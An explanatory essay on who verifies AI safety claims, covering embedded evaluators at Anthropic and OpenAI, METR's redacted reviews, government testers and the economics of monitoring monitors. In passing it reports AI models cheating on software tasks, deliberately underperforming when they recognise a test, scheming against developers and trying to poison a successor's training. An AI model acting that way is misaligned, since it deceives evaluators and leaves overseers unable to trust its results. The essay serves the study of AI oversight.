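# Who verifies the verifiers in AI oversight shared among several parties

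## Who vouches for what when an AI system is checked?

AI oversight means finding out whether an AI system, and the company behind it, are as safe as the company reports. Few of the people who depend on the answer can check this themselves. A hospital that pays to use a language model cannot inspect the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour), and a legislator cannot rerun its safety tests. They take the word of the developer that trained the model, the cloud provider whose machines run it, an outside auditor or evaluator, or a government body. An auditor checks a company against a standard and gives an opinion, while an evaluator tests a model or a safeguard and reports the results. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six large American companies agreed in December 2026 to hire external auditors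 by the end of that month, under a voluntary four-part accord with the White House.

A house sale illustrates the main terms. The buyer cannot judge the roof, so she hires a surveyor and relies on his report. The surveyor is a *verifier*, someone whose statements others rely on instead of checking for themselves. His signed report is an *attestation*, a statement by a named party that something is so. The bank that lends the money accepts the report only if the surveyor belongs to a professional body, which in turn answers to a ministry. A *trust topology* is the pattern of who checks whom and whose statements are accepted. If every verifier needs another to check it, the result is a *regress*. In practice people stop checking at some point. The bank, for example, accepts the land registry's entry as final without investigating the registry. This makes the registry a *root of trust*, a party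 or device whose statements people accept without a further check. In remote attestation, where a chip signs a report of the software it is running, the root is the chip's manufacturer, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains.

Suppose the surveyor gets most of his work from the estate agents whose houses he inspects. Over the years he starts to describe damp as "minor", though nobody offers him money. This is *capture*, in which a verifier comes to serve the party it checks, with or without a bargain. If he and the seller agree to leave a cracked foundation out of the report, that is *collusion*, an open or tacit agreement to mislead the people who rely on it. Capture is often harder to spot because there may be no deal to uncover.

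### One claim, six links

Here is a sentence that an AI company might put in front of a customer or a minister: the model that customers use passed its biological-risk tests, and it runs with the safeguards that the testers examined. (A biological-risk test measures whether a model could help someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen. The safeguards include filters that block such requests.) It reads as one claim, but it gives the reassurance it seems to give only if six things are true:

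1. The tests measure the right thing.
2. The testers ran them properly.
3. The model they tested is the model customers get.
4. The safeguards they examined are on.
5. No other copy runs elsewhere without those safeguards.
6. The published report is the one the testers wrote.

The table shows what each party can usually see. A contract or law can let a party see more. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access to its staff and systems, sees more than the outside evaluator in the table.

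| Link | Developer | Cloud provider | Outside evaluator | Government body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right tests | Sees its own test designs; can miss threats it has not thought of | Sees nothing useful | Sees its own tests and any the developer shares; lacks secret intelligence on threats | May hold secret intelligence; sees the developer's tests only if it gets them |
| Proper running | Sees its own runs in full, but not an outsider's private ones | Sees that jobs ran, not what they tested | Sees its own runs in full; knows the developer's from documents | Sees its own runs; knows the others from reports |
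| Same model | Has records of both versions | Sees which machines serve customers, but not which version the testers had | Sees the copy it received, not what customers get later | Sees the copy it received, not what customers get later |
| Safeguards on | Sees the live settings | Sees filters it adds itself, seldom the developer's | Sees whether sample requests get through, not the settings | Sees the same from outside, plus any records it can demand |
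| No other copy | Knows the copies it made, not stolen ones | Sees its own machines, often without knowing what they run; cannot see other clouds | Sees the copies the company discloses | Can question several companies; has no full list |
| Unaltered report | Sees draft and final text | Sees neither draft | Sees both; may have to keep the differences secret | Sees both only if it gets the unredacted report |

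The developer can see most of what is in the table, but it also has the most to gain from a favourable result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that a developer's own unverified results give "very little confidence" by themselves. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues described the same trade-off using idealised types of auditor. Internal auditors have ready access but private interests, auditors the company picks have a reason to be lenient if they want to be picked again, and public bodies face public scrutiny but cannot shift their resources quickly.

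Deciding whether a test measures the right thing takes knowledge of biology and judgement. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method for testing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Scores exceeded the baselines on three of the four biology evaluations, so much depended on the fourth, ProtocolQA, and METR asked for extra checks on it. OpenAI reported adopting nine of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR judged that the company had at least partly dealt with all six urgent ones. That is a decent result for a voluntary review, but a customer who reads only "passed" would not know how much depended on one test. Fuller company reports would help. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares such reports with a checklist named STREAM, includes examples where more detail would make a result easier to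 interpret, such as detail on the human experts used as a yardstick for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A well-chosen test can still produce a misleading score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists several causes: the model refuses the question, the task is broken, the answers were in the training data, or the model recognises a test and underperforms on purpose. Refusals and deliberate underperformance matter most for a dangerous-capability test, because both make the model look safer than it is. Too small a budget of tokens (the word-pieces a model reads and writes) has the same effect. In hacking exercises that the UK AI Security Institute ran, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million.

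Even careful testers can get very different figures from the same runs. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. METR estimated how long a task, measured in human working time, the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement. Biology tests raise the same problem of deciding what counts as a pass.

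Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that even with sound tests and competent testers, a safety claim about a hosted model contains two assertions. The first is that some configuration had the claimed property, and the second is that people who use the model's name reach that same configuration. They call the claim "unbound" if nobody can later trace the name back to the configuration. An unbound claim may be true of some configuration, but no one can establish which one.

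Researchers tested whether a model name keeps referring to the same system by sending OpenAI's service a fixed prompt over two months in spring 2026, collecting 69,600 observations across six model names. Each answer came with an identifier that OpenAI documents as marking the backend configuration. The steadiest name, a dated snapshot that developers treat as fixed, returned 37 different identifiers, and the least steady returned 223. Different identifiers do not necessarily mean different models, because OpenAI does not publish precisely what the identifier covers, and a change of hardware or serving software might alter it without changing the model's behaviour. But an outsider who has only the name and the identifier cannot show that today's system is the same as last month's. A test of OpenAI's own service also does not automatically apply to the model of the same name on Microsoft's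 Azure cloud, since the shared name does not prove that both hosts run the same thing.

Testers need safeguards off to measure what a model can do and on to measure how well the safeguards work. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens, for example, also hides what the model knows about them. OpenAI therefore gave METR both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version (the name suggests one without guardrails). The two sets of results come from different configurations, and the customer's may match neither. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists changes that can make the live system differ from the audited one even when the weights stay the same, such as a relaxed filter threshold, a different safety classifier, or new routing for some users or at some times of day. An outsider can send requests and examine the responses, but *The Invisible Editorial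 Layer* (2026) argues that this cannot in general establish which filters and settings produced them.

Nobody has a complete view of the copies of an AI system, and good filters on the public product do nothing about a copy without them elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues note that, besides the public version, a developer may hold research models, previews for partners, versions tuned for one customer, and weights that it has sent to a customer's own data centre. No list includes stolen copies. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave an outside evaluator access to their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This revealed some of the models that weren't public, but only those the companies chose to disclose. Brundage and colleagues call the task of confirming that nothing important is missing the "completeness problem", and the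 lower two of the four audit levels they propose cannot detect undisclosed training runs.

The company being checked may also have a say in what the verifier publishes. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said it understood this review as a check for confidential material and that the review changed no conclusions. It also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. Companies have a fair reason to want a redaction right, the right to remove confidential material before publication, but the public then depends on the verifier to judge whether the missing parts mattered. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* discloses that, for a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR read a version with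 five passages that the public version omits.

### How true statements fail to add up

Suppose all four parties make true statements. The developer reports that the model passed its biology tests in May. An evaluator reports that it found nothing alarming in the copy it received. A government body reports that it examined the model before release, perhaps under the US framework, described in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), that provides for up to thirty days of access. The cloud provider certifies that its machines are secure. None of them has reported which filters were on in August, so the claim about what customers were using that month has no support.

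Readers can also misunderstand which capabilities an evaluation covered. In November 2025 METR evaluated another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and said it had not assessed chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities. Someone who hears only that METR evaluated the model could easily assume that it had. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when a person mistakes a correct finding about a part for a finding about the whole.

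Gaps also arise when each party assumes another has done the checking. For the same evaluation, METR relied on a list of assurances from OpenAI, including that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's relevant capabilities. METR published the list and openly said it had "not independently verified these statements". But a customer who relies on METR for these points is indirectly relying on OpenAI, and if a regulator then cites METR, the assurance has passed through three organisations without any of the later ones testing it.

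Even with no gaps, a chain of attestations is less likely to hold than any single link. If each of the six links above has an independent 95% chance of holding, the chance that all six hold is $0.95^6$, or about 74%. To be 95% sure of the whole chain, a reader would need to be about 99.1% sure of every link. One neglected link lowers the chance much further. If nobody has checked the filters and there is a 50% chance that they are on, with the other five links still at 95%, the chance that all six hold drops to about 39%.

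The 95% is only an illustration, and independence is a strong assumption. Without it, the chance that all six links hold could be anywhere from 70%, if no two failures ever coincide, to 95%, if they always do. Shared failures therefore don't necessarily make a chain less reliable, but they do reduce the extra safety people expect from a second checker on the same link. Two checkers who each miss one fault in twenty will both miss only one in 400 if their misses are independent, but still one in twenty if they always miss the same faults.

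Any such arrangement therefore raises two questions. One is who checks each checker, including the official ones. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported concerns about the independence of the US government's centre for AI safety, whose staff have been reporting informally to a White House office. The other is what happens when checkers share an interest. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access and tokens for its work. A second evaluator will not help much if it also needs the company's permission to do its job.

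## How independent are today's outside checks on AI companies?

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this practice misses important risks. A model can do harm inside the company long before the public can use it, for instance by trying to poison the training of its successor. Risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, cites a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Apollo's view, no test of a final version could have caught it, because the problem arose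 much earlier in development.

Embedded evaluators could see those earlier stages. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised them "employee-like access", and Sam Altman of OpenAI responded with a similar promise. By mid-November both companies had made arrangements, on quite different terms.

Outside checks are still the smaller part of AI testing. A study of evaluators' funders presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, covered 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside their models. Of the 519 evaluations it counted, 68% were internal. Developers choose which tests to report in system cards, and a simple count gives a short quiz the same weight as a month of probing. The share of outside tests also does not show how independent the testers were, which depends on who chose them, who pays them, what they can see and publish, and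 who can end the work.

### Anthropic's two levels of access

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a six-member team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic supplied the team with equipment and workspace. The team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic has no veto over what the team publishes (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require some redactions.

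Anthropic argues that it cannot publish all the evidence about its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets about computing and training. So it shows the evidence to evaluators such as METR, who publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can. The public then relies on METR's reading instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement only if METR is competent and free to disagree.

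METR had less formal freedom before. Five days after the announcement, it published a review done on the old terms, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's check. Still, outsiders can't easily tell whether an unused veto affected a review, because a reviewer who knows that the company can stop publication may soften a sentence in advance, and a list of redactions wouldn't show that. There is no sign that this happened here.

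METR's pilot with four companies in early 2026 also had tighter terms. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public information could appear in the public version.

METR published its approach to risk assessment on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. Under that approach, METR had the right in its November work at Anthropic to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

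Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biological-risk nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, and that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

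In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in their confidence in the technology, whoever pays for the evaluation, even if one client's fees may matter little to a firm of its size. Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

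### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess whether OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

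NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, and reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He still welcomed the pilot, because the partners are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily, and he hoped it would lead to the fuller access Altman had promised.

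*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of Transluce's access. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can work with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought (the text a model produces while working towards an answer), selected safety tests, many transcripts and OpenAI's written safety arguments. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI covers the computing costs but pays Transluce nothing.

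Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two limits. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models, even if it finds that one deceived its testers. The second limit covers the stage of development that Apollo considers most neglected.

The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions. Appealing to the committee is better than appealing to the staff who run the tests, but the committee is still part of the organisation under assessment.

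A more unusual restriction in Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, bars Apollo from publishing information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team skipped a safety test before a training run. Apollo can publish this if it obtains records that show the gap. Without such records, it can publish only if OpenAI confirms something against its own interest.

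Such a rule is sensible in that people misremember or talk about work they know only second-hand, and a company should have a chance to correct mistakes. But the remarks that most need an outside check are the ones a company would rather not confirm. When OpenAI does attest to a remark, the evidence is still a statement by OpenAI, much like the assurances METR had to take on trust in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

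Apollo has some protection. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, and OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls such rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as an essential part of the deal. A published refusal would be awkward for OpenAI, which gives it some reason to attest. That reason is weaker when Apollo can't be specific, because few readers would be troubled to learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm one unnamed point about training.

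Two of the four evaluators have other ties to OpenAI. Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, including on tests of OpenAI's methods for preventing scheming, so it will now assess a programme it has already helped to examine. That gives it useful knowledge, and perhaps some attachment to the earlier work. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, the other evaluator, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience. Goodfire's findings may be valuable to them without giving the public much of an outside check.

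The table compares three of the arrangements at the two companies.

| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each team member |
| Who pays | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Anthropic | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
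| What it may see | Internal tools and systems, almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk staff | Less than METR | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| What it may publish | Its own conclusions, subject to redactions but no veto | Less than METR | Its own report, subject to redactions and without results on internal-only models |
| How long it lasts | Ongoing, by Anthropic's promise | Both firms plan to invest over five years | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |

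### What METR could and could not publish in November

METR's high-access work at Anthropic produced two reports on 5 November 2026, and they are the best available test of how much an evaluator can publish on such terms. They examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this because if AI systems speed up the development of their successors, dangerous capabilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

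In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version as well as the public one, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and judged that this was more likely too high than too low, though it considered an overall speed-up of more than two plausible. From the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators, and it considered "roughly two" more informative than "less than two".

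The public sentence was literally consistent with that figure, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the gap is only 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty, and a reader could easily have taken "not yet" to mean a comfortable margin. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

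In the second report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

So METR could publish that Anthropic had understated the acceleration, but not most of its reasons for concluding this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR disclosed this at the top of the report, included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and stated that its descriptions covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

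These disclosures are valuable because readers know that METR saw more than it printed, and roughly where the gaps are, so they can decide how far to rely on its judgement. If the redactions were silent, readers could not tell whether the evidence was thin or hidden. Disclosure also discourages redaction, because a company that removes most of the evidence has to expect headlines like Brinsa's.

Readers can't repeat METR's reasoning because they can't see the redacted evidence. That matters particularly in this case because another expert might well interpret the evidence differently. METR reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect, so the descriptions may be vaguest where readers most need detail.

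Anthropic's reason for redacting may also skew the evidence that gets published. A rival learns more from evidence that a technique greatly speeds up research than from evidence that it achieved little. So a company that redacts for this reason, even in good faith, will tend to remove the evidence for rapid acceleration and leave the evidence against it. METR saw both kinds before it reached its conclusions, but outsiders who test those conclusions against the published evidence will probably find less support than METR had.

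The November reports are good evidence that METR will publish an unwelcome finding about a company that gives it access. It had already done so in May 2026, when it judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration.

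But none of these findings would have forced Anthropic to withdraw a model, and METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low. The arrangement would face a much harder test if an outside reviewer concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to keep running.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies do not make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Even a perfectly independent evaluator therefore has to offer a judgement. If the evidence stays private, other researchers cannot learn from that judgement or use it to develop better standards.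 According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, which is in early talks to evaluate Anthropic, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

### Money, social ties and revocable access

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered with a flat "No", arguing that METR is not meaningfully independent, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The essay appeared in mid-September, shortly after Amodei's promise and before METR's team had started its new work.

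The evidence for the first charge comes from METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. Under the rules for accountants, someone who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks that under such rules METR would probably have to recuse itself from work on Anthropic. Ties like these can lead to capture, because an evaluator may find it unpleasant to accuse a friend's team of carelessness, or find the friend's explanation easier to believe than a stranger's.

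METR is strict about money. It is funded mainly by donations and accepts neither company funding nor donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept free tokens from the companies, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. Gyges draws on these disclosures for its information about the social ties, and credits METR for its candour. However, disclosing a tie doesn't show readers how much it influenced a report.

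A ban as strict as the accountants' could also exclude many of the people who can spot a misleading safety evaluation, because frontier AI is a small field and they have probably worked or socialised with the people who design such evaluations. One compromise would be to keep people with close personal ties to a company off the team that assesses it, but let them assess other companies.

Transluce has a different rule on funding. It may accept money from AI developers and their employees, even for evaluations, provided that it discloses this. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that in 2025 it received 6% of its revenue from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing directly from developers and had carried out no paid evaluations. Transluce's pilot is at OpenAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic, so a sceptic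 could suspect it of harshness towards OpenAI as easily as of leniency towards Anthropic. There is no evidence of either, but a reader who looked only for payments from the company under assessment would miss the possibility of harshness towards OpenAI.

The criticism that outside evaluators are thinly staffed is now somewhat weaker, at least where money is concerned. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Its website lists 25 technical staff besides its leadership. Between late September and early November it published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, the assessment of research acceleration, and a three-week test, run with Redwood Research, of OpenAI's internal monitoring. That is a lot of work for a group this size, and it shows how many of the world's outside checks depend on a few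 dozen people.

A small evaluator has to protect the secrets it learns. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A company can reasonably cite such risks when it limits what an evaluator may take away, but a company that wants to show less can use the same argument.

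The objection that a company can revoke an evaluator's access is harder to answer. In his essay, Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside some banks. A bank supervisor has legal authority and stays whether or not the bank likes the findings, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. METR could make an expulsion public, and the prospect of bad press would deter Anthropic to some extent. But METR also has a reason to protect its access, since it can discover much less from outside. It might let a minor matter pass so that it is still there for a major one, and it would decide for itself which matters are minor.

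Gyges went further and wrote that presenting METR as a meaningful check was suspicious enough to look like an attempt to evade oversight. The November reports count against that reading. METR said publicly that Anthropic had understated a risk and disclosed how much evidence the company had redacted, which a company seeking only a flattering endorsement would not have wanted. The reports do not resolve the narrower complaint that all this happened with Anthropic's permission.

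### Government testers

A government tester could have the legal authority that METR lacks, but the two best-known ones began without it. The British government created what is now the UK AI Security Institute inside a ministry in 2023 and gave it no statutory power to demand access to models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops measurements and standards and does not regulate AI companies. CAISI's predecessor got access to OpenAI and Anthropic models through voluntary agreements that both companies signed in August 2024.

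Government testers that work by agreement share METR's basic weakness, which is that the company can refuse them. They are otherwise better placed, because taxpayers fund them, the company does not select them, and they may have secret intelligence about threats. A company may also hesitate to refuse a government that buys its products and can pass laws about them.

Government testing bodies are more exposed to politicians than a nonprofit is. Early in 2025 the UK government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its AI institute's name and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A few months later the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped "Safety" from the name of the American body. He also told the renamed centre to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. A body that tests American models and also defends American companies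 abroad has a reason to avoid findings that would embarrass those companies.

Changes in leadership can also affect a government evaluator's independence. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* relayed reports that CAISI would get a new director, Chris Fall. PBS News later reported concerns about CAISI staff answering informally to a White House office, which also exposes the agency to political pressure. An official who softens a finding to please a minister misleads the public as much as an auditor who does so to please a client. The public may also find the official's changes harder to notice, since a government can classify the evidence and need not negotiate redactions with anyone.

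Government and nonprofit testers are also less separate than they look. METR lists the UK's AI Security Institute among its funders, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to give the European AI Office technical assistance. METR's rules allow both because neither is an AI company. But the institute's funding of METR is relevant to whether the two count as independent checks.

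## Does every verifier need another verifier?

METR checks what Anthropic reports about its models, and somebody could check METR. That somebody would then need a supervisor too. The worry is very old. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards whom a husband hires to watch his wife. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Nobody should rely on a verifier's statement unless someone has checked the verifier.
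2. Whoever checks the verifier also makes a statement that people rely on.
3. So the checker needs a checker, and the checking never ends.

If that were right, no finite set of auditors, evaluators and regulators could justify confidence in an AI system. But the checking can stop in three ways. People can accept one party's word without a check, which makes that party a root of trust and an exception to step 1. The checkers can check one another in a circle, so that each has a checker and no new one is needed. Or the check can be repeatable by anyone, in which case step 2 fails because people who doubt the checker can repeat the check themselves.

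Step 1 also sets a higher standard than most people need. Suppose an evaluator gets one case in ten wrong, and a supervisor catches nine in ten of those errors. That leaves an error rate of 1%, which may be good enough. If there is a 20% chance that the supervisor is secretly serving the company and catches nothing, the rate rises to 2.8%. A third checker might lower it again, but at some point the extra safety doesn't justify adding another. So only someone who wants certainty needs an endless chain. Anyone relying on a finite chain still needs some reason to trust its last checker, since most of that 2.8% comes from the chance that the supervisor is dishonest.

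### Hurwicz's ways out

Leonid Hurwicz shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result. In his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), he argued that rules do not enforce themselves, even at a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. Some economists had claimed that such an equilibrium needs no enforcement, but Hurwicz replied that they were comparing only the legal strategies. In his "true game", players can also cheat, and the rules hold only if cheating would leave players worse off than complying. For example, an auditor's code may forbid favours from clients, but an unscrupulous auditor will still weigh the favour against the risk of getting caught.

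The regress arises because enforcers are also players in the true game. Hurwicz remarked that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". He then described several situations in which enforcement works anyway, drawing on everyday observation rather than data.

Some enforcement needs no guard. Hurwicz's example is a device that slashes the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit. He thought this was the least important case. He gave more weight to "intervenors", people such as honest judges whose ethics rule out corruption and who have the power or standing to discourage it in others. He thought such people were rare but did exist.

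Hurwicz's more interesting cases don't depend on anyone's virtue. Suppose the inspectors who enforce a safety law and their supervisors are all corrupt, but the supervisors are elected. Voters who want the law's protection can vote them out, which gives the supervisors a selfish reason to make the inspectors do their job. In another example, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Unelected higher judicial officials set up a sting and had the culprits arrested, which helped the officials' careers and protected them from blame.

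Hurwicz also sketched a circle of three guards. The first guards a treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. Hurwicz said this works if watching succeeds in producing truthful behaviour, but that assumes most of what a sceptic would want him to prove. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objected that the circle looks vulnerable to collusion, because each guard has some indirect control over his own guard. The first guard can go easy on the third, who goes easy on the second, who goes easy on the first. A straight chain of purely selfish monitors is no safer in Strulovici's model, where neighbours can bribe each other and rewards have an upper limit. Accreditation bodies that review each other face the same risk of collusion.

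The lecture refutes the claim that the regress always defeats enforcement, since one working example is enough for that. It is much less useful for predicting where enforcement will work. Hurwicz said this depends on the society and the goal, and mentioned Prohibition as a law that nobody managed to enforce effectively. Also, voters can punish only what they find out about, which is a serious limit when the evidence about an AI company is confidential.

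### Testing a monitor with known answers

The officials in Hurwicz's story set up their sting because it happened to suit them. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, turned a similar idea into a standing contract for a monitor whose work takes effort and whose observations nobody else can see.

The working paper, Rahman (2010), opens with Ann, a restaurant owner who is too busy to count the till herself. She hires Bob to count it every night and report any mismatch with the bills. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, Bob will give whichever report earns the bonus without counting. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but no reason to count either.

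In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. She pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch on those nights and no mismatch on the others. Bob can't tell which report will earn his wage unless he counts the money.

Suppose that counting costs Bob effort worth \$10 and that Ann takes money on a random one night in ten. She pays \$150 for a correct report on those nights and \$20 for a correct report on the others. If nobody else is stealing, Bob's options look like this:

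| What Bob does | Average pay per night | Cost of effort | What he gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and reports truthfully | \$18 + \$15 = \$33 | \$10 | \$23 |
| Never counts, always reports no mismatch | \$18 | \$0 | \$18 |
| Never counts, always reports a mismatch | \$15 | \$0 | \$15 |

Bob earns the most by counting honestly, even though Ann never watches him count. The reward on planted nights has to be large because those nights are rare. If Ann plants a fault with probability $q$, counting costs Bob $c$, and finding a planted fault earns him $w$, then counting is better for him than always reporting "no mismatch" only when $qw > c$. Here the reward must exceed \$100. If Ann took money only one night in a hundred, it would have to exceed \$1,000. Rahman acknowledges that his results can require arbitrarily large payments and that real budgets have limits. In his numerical example the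 monitor is indifferent between checking and resting, so a real employer would have to pay somewhat more.

Ann needs the planted faults even if her staff are honest. If everyone always behaves, Bob has nothing to find and stops counting, and then the staff have no reason to behave. Rahman makes the same point with a formal model of a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. The owner secretly asks Friday to slack off now and then, and pays Robinson for reporting correctly whether Friday worked. The owner loses a little output each time Friday slacks off. Rahman suggests that a harmless signal, such as Friday changing the colour of his socks, would avoid the loss.

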